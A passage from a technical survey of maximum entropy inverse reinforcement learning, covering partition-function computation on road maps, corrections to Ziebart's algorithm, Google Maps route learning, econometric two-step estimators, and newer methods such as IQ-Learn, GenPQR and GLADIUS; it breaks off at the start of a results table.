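On a real map, the ways onward depend on where the driver is, but not on how she got there. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from state s to the destination. Every such path is a first step followed by a path from the next state s′, so on a deterministic map

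Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) Z(s′), with Z = 1 at the destination

This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. It needs additive rewards. A flat daily fee that covers all toll roads breaks this condition, because the second toll road of the day is free. The analyst can fix this by adding to the state whether the driver has already paid, which doubles the number of states. Ten separate fees would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

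### The backward and forward passes

Ziebart and colleagues compute the gradient with a method similar to the forward-backward algorithm for conditional random fields, which are log-linear models for labelling sequences. Suppose a driver can go from home to work by a direct road with reward −2, or take a ring road with reward −1 to a junction. From the junction, the driver can reach work by a bridge with reward −1 or a tunnel with reward −2.

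1. The backward pass starts at the destination. At the junction, Z = e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 0.503. At home, Z = e⁻² + e⁻¹ × 0.503 = 0.320.
2. The probability of each action is its share of the Z at that state. The ring road gets e⁻¹ × 0.503/0.320 = 58% and the direct road 42%. At the junction, the bridge gets 73% and the tunnel 27%.
3. The forward pass starts at home with probability 1 and multiplies by the action probabilities. The driver reaches the junction 58% of the time, crosses the bridge 42% of the time and uses the tunnel 16% of the time.

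F(θ) is the sum of the roads' features weighted by these frequencies, and the gradient is F(E) − F(θ). Listing the three paths gives the same probabilities. For the causal model, the soft Bellman equations replace the first step, and the other two steps stay the same.

Each round of the backward pass covers every combination of state, action and next state, so a gradient step takes on the order of |S|²|A|L operations, where L is the length of the longest path. On a road map, most of those combinations are impossible, and the number of operations is closer to the number of permitted turns times L. The Pittsburgh network has about 900,000 turns. If the longest trip has 300 segments, a pass takes some 270 million operations, or about a second on a modern processor. However, each destination is a separate MDP and needs its own backward pass. With 1,850 training trips to different destinations,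 a gradient step takes about 10¹² operations for the two passes together, which is slow even though the number of operations does not grow exponentially with L.

An ordinary computer rounds exp(−800) to zero, so a long trip with that weight would disappear from the sum. Programmers therefore store log Z and add terms with the identity log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c), where c is the largest xᵢ.

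### Corrections to the 2008 algorithm

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) show in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm doesn't always compute the gradient of the trajectory model's likelihood. Ziebart confirmed to them that the algorithm is approximate. A 2010 revision has the same problem.

Their counterexample is an environment where actions make no difference. For example, if a person moves at random between two places with rewards 0 and 1, the 2008 approximation gives a probability of e/(1+e), or 73%, that she is in the better place. The published forward pass uses the real transition probabilities and gives 50%.

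Snoswell and colleagues call the second answer incorrect, which is true if it is meant as the gradient of that likelihood. But it does describe what would happen to a real person, whose choices cannot affect where she ends up. Their exact algorithm computes the probability of being in a state at time t as the total weight of all paths into it, times the total weight of all paths out of it, divided by Z. It therefore fits the trajectory model faithfully, including the way that model treats chance outcomes as if the person had chosen them.

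They also derive the approximation more cleanly, as the path distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics among those with the right feature averages. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected difference in log-probability), and the dynamics serve as Dudík and colleagues' default distribution.

In their tests, the exact algorithm did much better than the earlier versions. On FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid with random transitions, they fitted rewards to 50 demonstrations and repeated the experiment 50 times. The inverse learning error averaged 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for the 2010 version. With more demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error levelled off above zero, because even the optimal policy reaches the goal only 82% of the time. When they removed the failed attempts, the error fell to zero. This fits the model's bias,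 because without the failures the expert appears to be always lucky. The comparison didn't include the causal model.

The second test used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than choosing the shortest path. The map is deterministic, so random transitions can't explain this failure. A more likely cause is that the forward pass printed in 2008 swaps two states and so sends probability against the direction of travel. The 2010 version has them in the right order. The result is also little evidence about the Pittsburgh study, in which Ziebart and colleagues trained on a restricted class of good paths.

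However this dispute is resolved, Snoswell and colleagues made fitting faster by adding a dummy state where finished trips remain. Recorded trips differ in length, and their basic method handles each length separately, so the computation grows with L². The dummy state gives all trips the same length and brings the computation back to |S|²|A|L. This made fitting about 10 times faster on the 4×4 grid and 100 times faster on an 8×8 grid. In Porto, training still took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation.

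### When the sum is infinite

A map with a loop has infinitely many paths, because a driver can go round any number of times. Suppose a state has an exit with reward 0 and two loops that lead back to it, each with reward r. There are 2ⁿ paths that go round n times, and each has weight eʳⁿ, so

Z = Σₙ (2eʳ)ⁿ

With r = −0.5, the ratio 2eʳ is about 1.21 and the sum diverges. With r = −1, the ratio is about 0.74 and the sum is 1/(1 − 0.74), or about 3.8. The boundary is r = −log 2, about −0.69, where every term equals 1 and the sum still diverges. Negative rewards therefore don't guarantee convergence, because each extra loop has to reduce the weight of a path by a larger factor than it increases the number of paths.

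For a general map, let B be the matrix whose entry for non-destination states i and j is the sum of exp(reward) over the steps from i to j. The total weight of the paths that have not reached the destination after n steps comes from Bⁿ. In the long run, this weight is multiplied at each step by the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Z is finite if the spectral radius is below 1, and infinite if it is at or above 1 and every state can reach every other. Barnes and colleagues prove the cases above and below 1 in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their main text reverses the condition, but the proof in the appendix is correct.

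The spectral radius of B never exceeds its largest row sum, so Z is finite if every row sums to less than 1. This holds, for example, if no road segment has more than three ways onward and every step has a reward below −log 3, about −1.1.

Barnes and colleagues also prove that, for linear rewards, the weights that make Z finite form a convex set, so the fitting problem remains convex. The best weights lie inside this set whenever the recorded trips all end, because an infinite Z would give those trips zero probability. But a solver can leave the set while searching for them. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled these jumps by carefully choosing starting values, step sizes and stopping rules.

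Computation slows down well before the sum diverges. In the example with r = −1, about 15 rounds of the backward pass bring Z within 1% of its limit. With r = −0.7, it takes about 670.

Discounting keeps the soft value finite in the causal model, where it applies to entropy as well as reward. For a state with two self-loops of reward −0.5 and an exit of reward 0, the soft Bellman equation with γ = 0.9 is V = log(1 + 2exp(−0.5 + 0.9V)), which gives V of about 2.66. With γ = 1, the equation has no solution.

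Discounting the rewards, however, makes the problem worse in a sum over paths of every length. With γ = 0.9, the rewards of an endless series of loops at −0.5 add up to only −5. Every path therefore has a weight of at least e⁻⁵, while the number of paths keeps doubling. Loops with reward −1 now give an infinite sum too. Ziebart and colleagues wrote that Z always converges when rewards are discounted, which is true of the soft Bellman equations but not of this sum.

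### Paths that never repeat a state

Drivers rarely go in circles, and both the Pittsburgh and the Google Maps researchers discarded trips that did. A route model might therefore allow only simple paths, which visit no state twice. A finite map has finitely many of these, so Z is always finite, and log Z is still convex. But no one knows an efficient way to compute Z.

Dynamic programming fails when paths cannot revisit a state, because the available next steps depend on where the driver has already been. The state would have to include the set of other states she has visited, and with |S| states there are up to 2^|S| such sets. Enumerating the paths also quickly becomes impractical. A grid of 3×3 junctions has 12 simple paths between opposite corners, and a grid of 6×6 junctions has 1,262,816.

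At θ = 0 every path has weight 1, so Z is the number of simple paths from the start to the destination. Valiant proved in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979) that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, such as the truth assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for any #P-complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. Lyuu (2008) gives the example of directed graphs, where a simple algorithm can detect a cycle but no fast algorithm can count the cycles unless P = NP.

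Z is also hard to compute for another value of θ. Take a map with n states and give every step the reward log k, so that a path with L steps has weight kᴸ. A simple path has at most n − 1 steps. If k is larger than the number of simple paths (k = n! is enough), then all shorter paths together weigh less than a single path of n − 1 steps. Z is therefore at least kⁿ⁻¹ exactly when some simple path visits every state. Deciding whether such a path exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete, so an efficient method for computing Z would also solve that problem efficiently.

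One way to compute Z exactly is to allow only steps that bring the driver closer to the destination. No path can then repeat a state, so a single backward pass is enough. But any route that includes a step away from the destination then has probability zero, even if many drivers take it.

### Two cases with easy sums

In a continuous environment, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which has a closed form when the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic. For example, suppose a car is a distance s from the middle of its lane, and the driver shifts it by a, to s + a. Her reward is −qs² − ρa², which is linear in the weights q and ρ.

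If the soft value of the next position is −p times its square, plus a constant, then exp Q(s,a) is a bell curve in a. Its integral is known exactly, and the soft value of the current position is again quadratic, with

new p = q + ρp/(ρ + p)

The backward pass therefore updates one number instead of a table of infinitely many states. With q = ρ = 1, p settles at 1.62, and the driver's correction is normally distributed with variance 0.19 and mean −0.62s, which is the correction an optimal driver would make. Doubling both weights halves the variance but doesn't change the mean, so an analyst can estimate the scale of the reward from how much the corrections vary. With more dimensions, p becomes a matrix, but the method is the same. A quadratic reward has only one peak, so it can't describe a driver who is happy in either of two lanes.

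The other easy case is the linearly solvable MDP. Here a person chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Left alone, the system would follow known passive dynamics p(s′|s), and she pays for departing from them according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Bellman equation becomes

exp V(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′|s) exp V(s′)

which is linear in the unknown exp V. Her best policy gives s′ a probability proportional to p(s′|s) exp V(s′).

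Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, use this structure to recover the policy, the value function and the cost. The ratio of the policy to the passive dynamics gives the differences in V between states, and substituting V into the equation gives r. The log-probability of an observed step from s to s′ is, apart from a constant, V(s′) − log Σ p(·|s) exp V(·), which is concave in V. The analyst can therefore fit V by convex optimisation without solving an MDP for each trial reward. The result is also unique once the policy is known, which is unusual in IRL, but this uniqueness requires that the reward depend only on the state and that the passive dynamics be known.

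The main restriction is that such a model assumes the agent can change the probabilities of chance events, such as a coin toss, by accepting a large enough penalty. For physical systems, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, state the requirement that noise and controls act in the same subspace. For example, if gusts of wind can push a boat sideways, the helmsman must be able to steer it sideways too. A person betting on a fair coin doesn't meet this requirement because she can't influence how it lands.

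### Approximations for continuous spaces

Most continuous problems are neither linear-quadratic nor linearly solvable. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) approximates the reward near each demonstration, which avoids computing a full policy.

The idea is a Laplace approximation, which replaces a function near one point by a quadratic. Let u be the list of all d numbers that describe the expert's actions, g the gradient of the total reward at u, and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the reward really were quadratic, the integral over all other action sequences would be Gaussian, and the log-probability of u would be

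½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is zero when g = 0 and negative otherwise, so it favours rewards for which the expert couldn't have improved by small changes. The second term favours rewards that fall off steeply around what the expert did. For a linear reward and deterministic dynamics, g and H are linear in θ, and the expression is concave wherever −H is positive definite. Maximising the approximation there is therefore a convex problem and needs no integration over paths, but its maximum can differ from that of the true likelihood.

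The difference is large when there are several good options. Suppose a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the recorded driver went left. If the reward at the right peak is higher by 3 and the two peaks are equally wide, her choice is about 21 times less probable than if the left were the only option. The approximation omits this effect because it includes only the peak she chose. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage, since their method can learn from demonstrations that are only locally optimal, but it also learns nothing from distant alternatives that the expert rejected.

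Another approach estimates Z from sampled paths. The analyst draws paths with a known policy and weights each by exp(reward) divided by the probability of its actions under that policy. The transition probabilities cancel, so the analyst needs only a simulator. Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters proposed in 2011, uses this approach. Snoswell and colleagues show that this method has the same form as the trajectory model but stays close to a baseline policy as well as to the environment's dynamics. For paths of equal length, the two are the same if the baseline chooses actions uniformly.

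In linearly solvable problems, exp V(s) is the average of exp(total reward) over paths that follow the passive dynamics from s. Path-integral methods are named for this average over paths, which the analyst can estimate by running the system many times without control.

For a fixed sample, the estimate of log Z is still a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the fit stays convex, but an accurate estimate is harder to get. With 20 junctions, each offering a good turn with reward 0 and a bad turn with reward −2, dynamic programming gives Z = (1 + e⁻²)²⁰, about 12.7, in 20 multiplications. If the analyst instead samples paths by turning at random, nearly all of them contain many bad turns and have tiny weights. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 10,000 such paths are equivalent to about one path drawn from the model itself.

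A poor sample can also change the sign of the weights. Suppose an analyst of the original three routes samples only the toll road and the main road. Drivers average 13 minutes and 0.4 tolls, which no mixture of these two routes can produce, because a mixture averaging 0.4 tolls would average 12.4 minutes. The objective then rises without limit along the weights (1, 4), (2, 8), (3, 12) and so on, which would mean that drivers enjoy long trips and tolls. Adding the recorded routes to the sample prevents this. Better samplers closely match the current model's distribution, and later methods train a sampler alongside a neural reward.

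### Google Maps

The Google Maps system kept exact sums over part of each path and shortened the rest. Barnes and colleagues modelled the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states. Drives among the 110 million training trips averaged 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. The researchers wanted a reward rather than a policy, which would have to cover every combination of location and destination. With a reward, Google can compute each segment's reward once, store it, and answer requests with an ordinary route planner.

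They reduced the computation in several ways:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each.
- They merged segments that have only one way onward and split junctions that have unusually many. Training became 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy. Merging is exact for linear rewards but only approximate for neural ones.
- They started the backward pass from the reward of the best path from each state. The original method starts with zero weight everywhere except the destination, so it needs at least as many rounds as there are steps across the map. The new starting point saved 16% of the time.
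- They calculated soft values for only H steps and assumed that drivers follow the best path after that. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds this path quickly.

The last method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), includes three older ones as special cases. With H = 0 it is maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is Ramachandran and Amir's action model, and with unlimited H it is the trajectory model. Training with H = 10 was 70% faster than with the trajectory model and gave slightly better routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many options nearby and only a rough best route beyond.

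A finite H also guarantees that the sums are finite, but it loses concavity, even for linear rewards, for the same reason the action model does.

To choose a method, they tested all four in nine cities. The table gives the share of drives for which the best route under the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly. The reward in the first column uses ordinary features such as travel time and road type. The second gives every road segment its own weight, with an L1 penalty, and the third adds a neural network to the second.

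| Method | Ordinary features | Weight per segment | Plus neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Action model | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Trajectory model | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Google's existing formula, travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, matched 42.7%. Most of the improvement came from the weights for individual segments, which are linear in θ. The three probabilistic methods differed by less than half a percentage point. RHIP's lead over the next best method has a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.12 for two-wheelers, so it could be due to chance.

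Training the global model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are weights for individual road segments. The reported improvement of 16–24% in route quality is relative to the existing formula. The 16% is for driving worldwide, where the share of drives matched exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% is for two-wheelers in the test cities, since Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for them. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions, which if anything favours the old formula.

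Good route predictions didn't always come with good probabilities. Giving each segment its own weight in the trajectory model raised the share of exact matches by four percentage points, but worsened the average negative log-likelihood from 4.4 to 26.7. This does little harm in Google Maps, where a planner needs only the best route, but it would matter for an application that needs probabilities, such as predicting a driver's destination.

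Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what people want. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. The reward improves the directions, but it doesn't mean that drivers enjoy passing the gate.

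They also report several attempts that failed. The backward pass amounts to finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix, and numerical libraries have solvers for this. Arnoldi iteration, one such solver, gave accurate values near the destination but meaningless ones further away, some of them negative, because the entries shrink exponentially with distance and the solver doesn't work with logarithms. Solving the forward pass directly as a system of linear equations was faster on maps of up to about 10,000 states, but not on larger ones. Ranking the five or so candidate routes that the app already produces would have avoided the computation, but the route that the driver took was often not among them.

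Barnes and colleagues suggest that future systems could use one backward pass for all trips with the same destination. This would reduce the number of passes in each gradient step, but every change in the reward would still require new ones. Two-step estimators avoid this repeated planning by estimating the expert's policy first.

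## Fixing the policy first: estimators from econometrics and classification

Economists faced the heavy computation of repeated planning before the term IRL existed. In 1987 John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. Running costs rise with mileage, while a new engine is expensive but resets the mileage. Rust inferred the running and replacement costs from the mileages and Zurcher's decisions. Several of the methods below began as attempts to fit models of this kind, called dynamic discrete choice models, with less computation.

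### Shocks that the analyst does not see

A manager who acted optimally on mileage alone would replace every engine at the same mileage, which real managers don't do. To explain the variation, Rust proposed that the manager also sees things the analyst doesn't, perhaps a mechanic's report. In the model, the reward of action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), where the shocks ε(a) are drawn independently from a mean-zero Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). The manager sees new shocks at every step and picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

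From these assumptions, Rawat and Rust derive that action a is best with probability exp Q(s,a)/Σ exp Q(s,a′), and that the expected value of the best action is log Σ exp Q(s,a′). These are the soft Bellman equations of the causal entropy model, although the agents in Rust's model neither randomise nor value entropy.

The entropy bonus −log π(a|s) is also the average shock among the people who chose a. With the weights fitted to the three routes, the back road's reward is 1.61 below the main road's. The 10% of drivers who take the back road have an average shock of −log 0.1 = 2.30 for it, equivalent to 8.6 minutes of travel, so it is the best route for them.

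Ziebart and colleagues attribute the same variation to noise and imperfection. Choice data can't separate the two readings, but they have different implications for what is good for people. Suppose a city sends every driver down the main road. If the drivers who had been taking other roads were making mistakes, the average reward rises from −4.00 to −3.75, a gain equivalent to about 0.9 minutes per driver. If they had reasons the analyst couldn't see, they lose the benefit of acting on them, and the average falls from −3.06 to −3.75, a loss of about 2.6 minutes. Rawat and Rust also mention a third reading, common in IRL, in which people like to randomise, and say it isn't clear why they would.

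The convenient formulas require Gumbel shocks with the same scale for every action. Normally distributed shocks would require numerical integration. The shocks must also be independent over time, given the state, so they cannot represent a driver's lasting preference for the lake. The analyst also usually assumes that people's beliefs about what happens next match the actual transition probabilities.

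### The nested fixed-point method

Rust fitted the model with two nested loops. The outer loop searches over values of θ to maximize the likelihood, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for each value.

The inner loop can repeat the basic recursion, but each round only multiplies the error by γ. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 90 rounds at γ = 0.95 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Newton's method needs only a few steps, but each step solves a linear system with one equation per state. Each solve takes on the order of |S|³ operations, or 10¹² for 10,000 states. If the outer loop tries 100 values of θ and each takes five Newton steps, the analyst solves 500 such systems. Rawat and Rust cite a newer method by Oğuz and Bray (2026) that avoids the inner loop, with reported speedups of up to three orders of magnitude.

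The other difficulty is that the likelihood of a finite sample need not be concave in θ when transitions are random, and more computation doesn't change this.

### Two steps instead of two loops

In 1993 Hotz and Miller removed both problems by estimating the policy first. The simplest estimate π̂(a|s) is the share of people in state s who chose a. Under the model, the value of the next state is the average of Q(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′) over the actions people take there. Substituting π̂ for π gives

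Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′) − log π̂(a′|s′)]

where a′ follows π̂. With π̂ fixed, this equation is linear in Q, and its solution is linear in θ:

Q(s,a) = θ·F(s,a) + H(s,a)

F(s,a) is the expected discounted total of each feature when someone takes a in s and follows π̂ afterwards. H(s,a) is the discounted entropy of the later choices. They satisfy

F(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[F(s′,a′)]

H(s,a) = γE[−log π̂(a′|s′) + H(s′,a′)]

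With K features, the analyst solves K + 1 linear systems, one for each feature and one for H. The systems share the same matrix, so most of the computation is done only once. Neither F nor H depends on θ, so the analyst doesn't have to solve the systems again for each trial value of θ.

The second step fits θ by maximising the sum over recorded choices of

θ·F(s,a) + H(s,a) − log Σ exp(θ·F(s,a′) + H(s,a′))

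This is an ordinary logit log-likelihood. It is a linear function minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so it is concave in θ no matter how random the transitions are.

The earlier example of a non-concave likelihood shows what has changed. There, action a leads with equal probability to X, with options worth θ and −θ, or to Y, worth 0, and action b is worth 0. Suppose 80% of the people who reach X choose the option with reward θ. Taking a then yields an average feature total of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, and the entropy of the choice at X adds 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, so

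Q(a) = 0.3θ + 0.25

The exact soft value, ½ log(e^θ + e^−θ), is a convex curve in θ. The straight line touches the curve at θ = 0.69, the weight at which 80% is the correct share, and lies below it everywhere else. The two-step estimator thus replaces each convex value function with a tangent, which makes the likelihood concave.

### What the estimated policy costs

The tangent's accuracy depends on π̂, and estimating π̂ requires data from every state that people might reach. In the original version of the example, the only recorded person chose a and landed in Y, so the data include no choices at X. If the analyst assumes a 50/50 split there, Q(a) is 0.35 for every θ, and the likelihood is flat.

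Sparse data cause a milder version of the same problem. With 10,000 recorded choices spread evenly over 1,000 states, each share is estimated from ten choices, and an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling similar states reduces this noise but may average over people who behave differently.

Rawat and Rust describe the two-step estimator as less efficient than the nested fixed-point method because noise in π̂ carries over into the second step. The effect on values is small, though, because the exact value is the maximum of reward plus entropy over all policies, and near a maximum a small change in the policy has almost no effect. If the true share at X is 80% and the analyst estimates 70%, Q(a) at the true θ is too low by 0.014. If the estimate is 79%, it is too low by 0.00015.

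Aguirregabiria and Mira used this property in 2002 to show that first-stage noise does not affect the precision of θ̂ in large samples. Their estimator starts from the same formula for Q as the logit above, so with that formula θ̂ loses efficiency only in small samples. For small samples they proposed an iteration in which the analyst computes the softmax policy implied by θ̂, substitutes it for π̂, and fits the logit again. If the iterations converge, they give the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested fixed-point method, usually while solving the MDP far fewer times.

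Iterating recovers the efficiency of the full likelihood, but also its multiple peaks. Each logit in the sequence is concave, but the sequence as a whole is not guaranteed to be. In the example with one recorded person, starting from an 80/20 split at X makes the likelihood keep rising as θ increases, and starting from 20/80 makes it keep rising as θ decreases. The full likelihood also rises in both directions.

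IRL researchers arrived at a similar method through classification. Arora and Doshi describe SCIRL, by Klein and colleagues, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the scores θ·F(s,a). These scores leave out H. If a logit did the same in the example, it would need θ of about 1.5, more than twice the true value, to fit the 61% of people who choose a using the score 0.3θ alone.

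### Temporal differences

The K + 1 systems have an equation for every state and require the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) avoid both in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*. According to Rawat and Rust, their method keeps the two-step logit but approximates F and H by weighted sums of known basis functions ρ(s,a) and fits the coefficients to recorded transitions.

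For one feature f, the approximation is F(s,a) ≈ φ·ρ(s,a), and the coefficients φ solve

Σ ρ(s,a) [f(s,a) + γφ·ρ(s′,a′) − φ·ρ(s,a)] = 0

where the sum runs over recorded steps. The bracket is the temporal difference, the gap between the current estimate and a slightly better-informed one that uses the next step. Its average should be zero at every state and action, and the equation requires only that it be uncorrelated with the basis functions. With 50 basis functions this is a system of 50 equations, even if there are 10¹² states.

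The analyst has to choose basis functions that can represent F and H well, which is hard when the state has many dimensions. Adusumilli and Eckardt offer an alternative that fits a sequence of regressions, each predicting the feature plus the discounted estimate from the previous round. The regressions can use any prediction method, including a neural network, but this approach requires more computation. They also correct the second step's equations so that small errors in F and H have no first-order effect on θ̂.

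If the analyst knows the correct parametric form of the transition probabilities, full maximum likelihood is more precise. Adusumilli and Eckardt argue that this advantage disappears as the transition model gains parameters. They conjecture that their estimator is as precise as possible when the transition probabilities are unknown.

### Concave in Q, curved in the reward

Instead of fixing the policy, the analyst can change the unknown. In terms of the soft action values, the log-likelihood of a choice is

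Q(s,a) − log Σ exp Q(s,a′)

which is concave in Q. The transition probabilities don't appear in it. If Q can be any function, maximising the likelihood is plain classification: predict the action from the state. Every Q is also the solution of the soft Bellman equations for some reward, namely

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], with V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′,a′)

The analyst can fit a classifier and then compute a reward from it. Computing the reward also requires a normalising assumption, such as knowing the reward of one action in each state, because adding the same number to all the action values in a state doesn't change the predicted choices.

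The difficulty returns when the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features. In the example, the weights θ = 2 and θ = −2 both give Q(a) = 1.01. At the midpoint of these two solutions, both options at X have value 0 and Q(a) is still 1.01. No θ produces that combination, since θ = 0 gives Q(a) = 0.35. The set of admissible Q functions is therefore not convex, although the objective is concave. Rewriting the problem in terms of θ makes the set convex, but the objective may then not be concave.

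In 2012 Su and Judd proposed maximising the likelihood over θ and Q together, with the soft Bellman equations as constraints. These equations contain the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so their solutions form a curved set. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, describe the constraints as a convex polyhedron, but that description fits the inequalities in a linear programme for an ordinary MDP. Su and Judd reported that their method was much faster than the nested fixed-point method. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to a slow inner loop in the nested fixed-point method used for comparison, and say the two methods are about equally fast when Newton's method replaces that loop.

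### IQ-Learn

Some IRL methods alternate between adjusting a reward and finding the best policy for it. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) prove that for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward and vice versa. The best policy for a given Q-function is its softmax, so a single search over Q-functions can replace the alternating search over rewards and policies.

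The dual objective for causal entropy shows why this helps. It is the expert's average discounted reward minus V(s₀). Substituting the formula for r in terms of Q gives

E[Σ γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] − V(s₀)

where the expectation is over the expert's trajectories. V is convex in Q and appears only with a minus sign, so the objective is concave in Q for any transition probabilities. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) extends IQ-Learn to teams of agents, and cites this property (as convexity of the loss) as an advantage.

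On trajectories that run to a terminal state, where V is zero, the V terms sum to −Σ γᵗ V(sₜ). The objective is then the expected value of Σ γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)), which is the discounted log-likelihood of the actions. Without further terms, the method would therefore be classification. IQ-Learn adds a penalty on the reward, and this penalty affects which Q it selects.

That is good enough for imitation, but Kang and colleagues warn that the fitted Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation for the true reward, and that a reward computed from it can therefore be badly wrong.

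### Classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) starts with the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The exponentiated rewards in each state add to one, so V is zero everywhere and the softmax policy is π itself. The logarithm of a fitted classifier therefore explains the data perfectly without any planning. It also ranks other policies correctly, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

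To get a reward that is useful in other environments, the analyst states what the average reward in each state is, g(s), under some reference distribution over actions μ(a|s). Putting all of μ on one action covers the case in which the analyst knows that action's reward. The method, GenPQR, then has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier π̂(a|s) to the recorded actions.
2. Start with Q = 0. For each recorded step, compute log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), and regress these numbers on (s,a) to get a new Q. Repeat until Q settles.
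3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s).

In this procedure, Q is the value of following μ under the reward log π̂ − g. The equation for Q is linear because μ is fixed, just as the two-step estimator's equations are linear because π̂ is fixed. GenPQR doesn't need reward features or a transition model.

Van der Laan and Kallus bound the error of the recovered reward by the error in Q plus the error in log π̂, with the latter multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95. The bound also grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability, so it is looser when some actions are rare. The two-step estimator is less sensitive to rare actions because it weights −log π̂ by π̂, and the product tends to zero as π̂ does. GenPQR uses log π̂ without this weight, so halving an estimated probability shifts it by 0.69 whether the action is common or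 rare. The data must also cover the states that the reference policy μ would visit.

They compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues that learns values only from steps where people took the action whose reward was known. With 200 trajectories in which that action was rare, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories in which it was more common, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. All these simulations had deterministic transitions, so they give little evidence of how well the regressions average over chance outcomes.

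In another test with 20 actions, the analyst had a second data set that recorded outcomes but not actions. The analyst used it to estimate the average reward in each state, and used that estimate as g. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a single known action.

### GLADIUS

GenPQR fits the classifier and then the values. GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, fits a single Q to both requirements at once. It minimises the classification loss plus the squared Bellman error for the action whose reward the analyst knows:

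−log π(a|s) + [r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a)]²

where the second term counts only for that action. The data contain one next state for each step, not the expectation. Substituting the recorded V(s′) adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the squared error. If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the added amount is γ²/4 even when Q is exactly right, and minimising the sum favours value functions that make the next states look alike.

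GLADIUS removes this bias with a second function, ζ(s,a), fitted by regression to predict V(s′). The regression's average squared error estimates the variance, which GLADIUS subtracts. The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. The reward is then Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) computes only for state-action pairs that the data support.

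Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is generally not convex in Q, because of the Bellman error. They rely on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that for some c > 0

½‖∇g‖² ≥ c(g − g*)

where g is the objective and g* its minimum. Wherever the gradient is zero, g must equal g*, so gradient descent can't stop at a poor local minimum. The function x² + 3 sin² x meets this condition without being convex. Under it, the error in Q falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and at best in proportion to T^(−1/4) for T gradient steps. Halving the optimisation error can therefore take 16 times as many steps.

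The proof also needs a condition on the model of Q. Sufficiently wide neural networks satisfy it, as do linear models with enough independent features. Any model that satisfies the condition has at least as many parameters as there are distinct state-action pairs at which the algorithm evaluates Q.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated buses. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, a new engine costs 5, and γ is 0.95. Each bus has a record of 100 decisions. The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered reward.

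| Buses | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Classification only |
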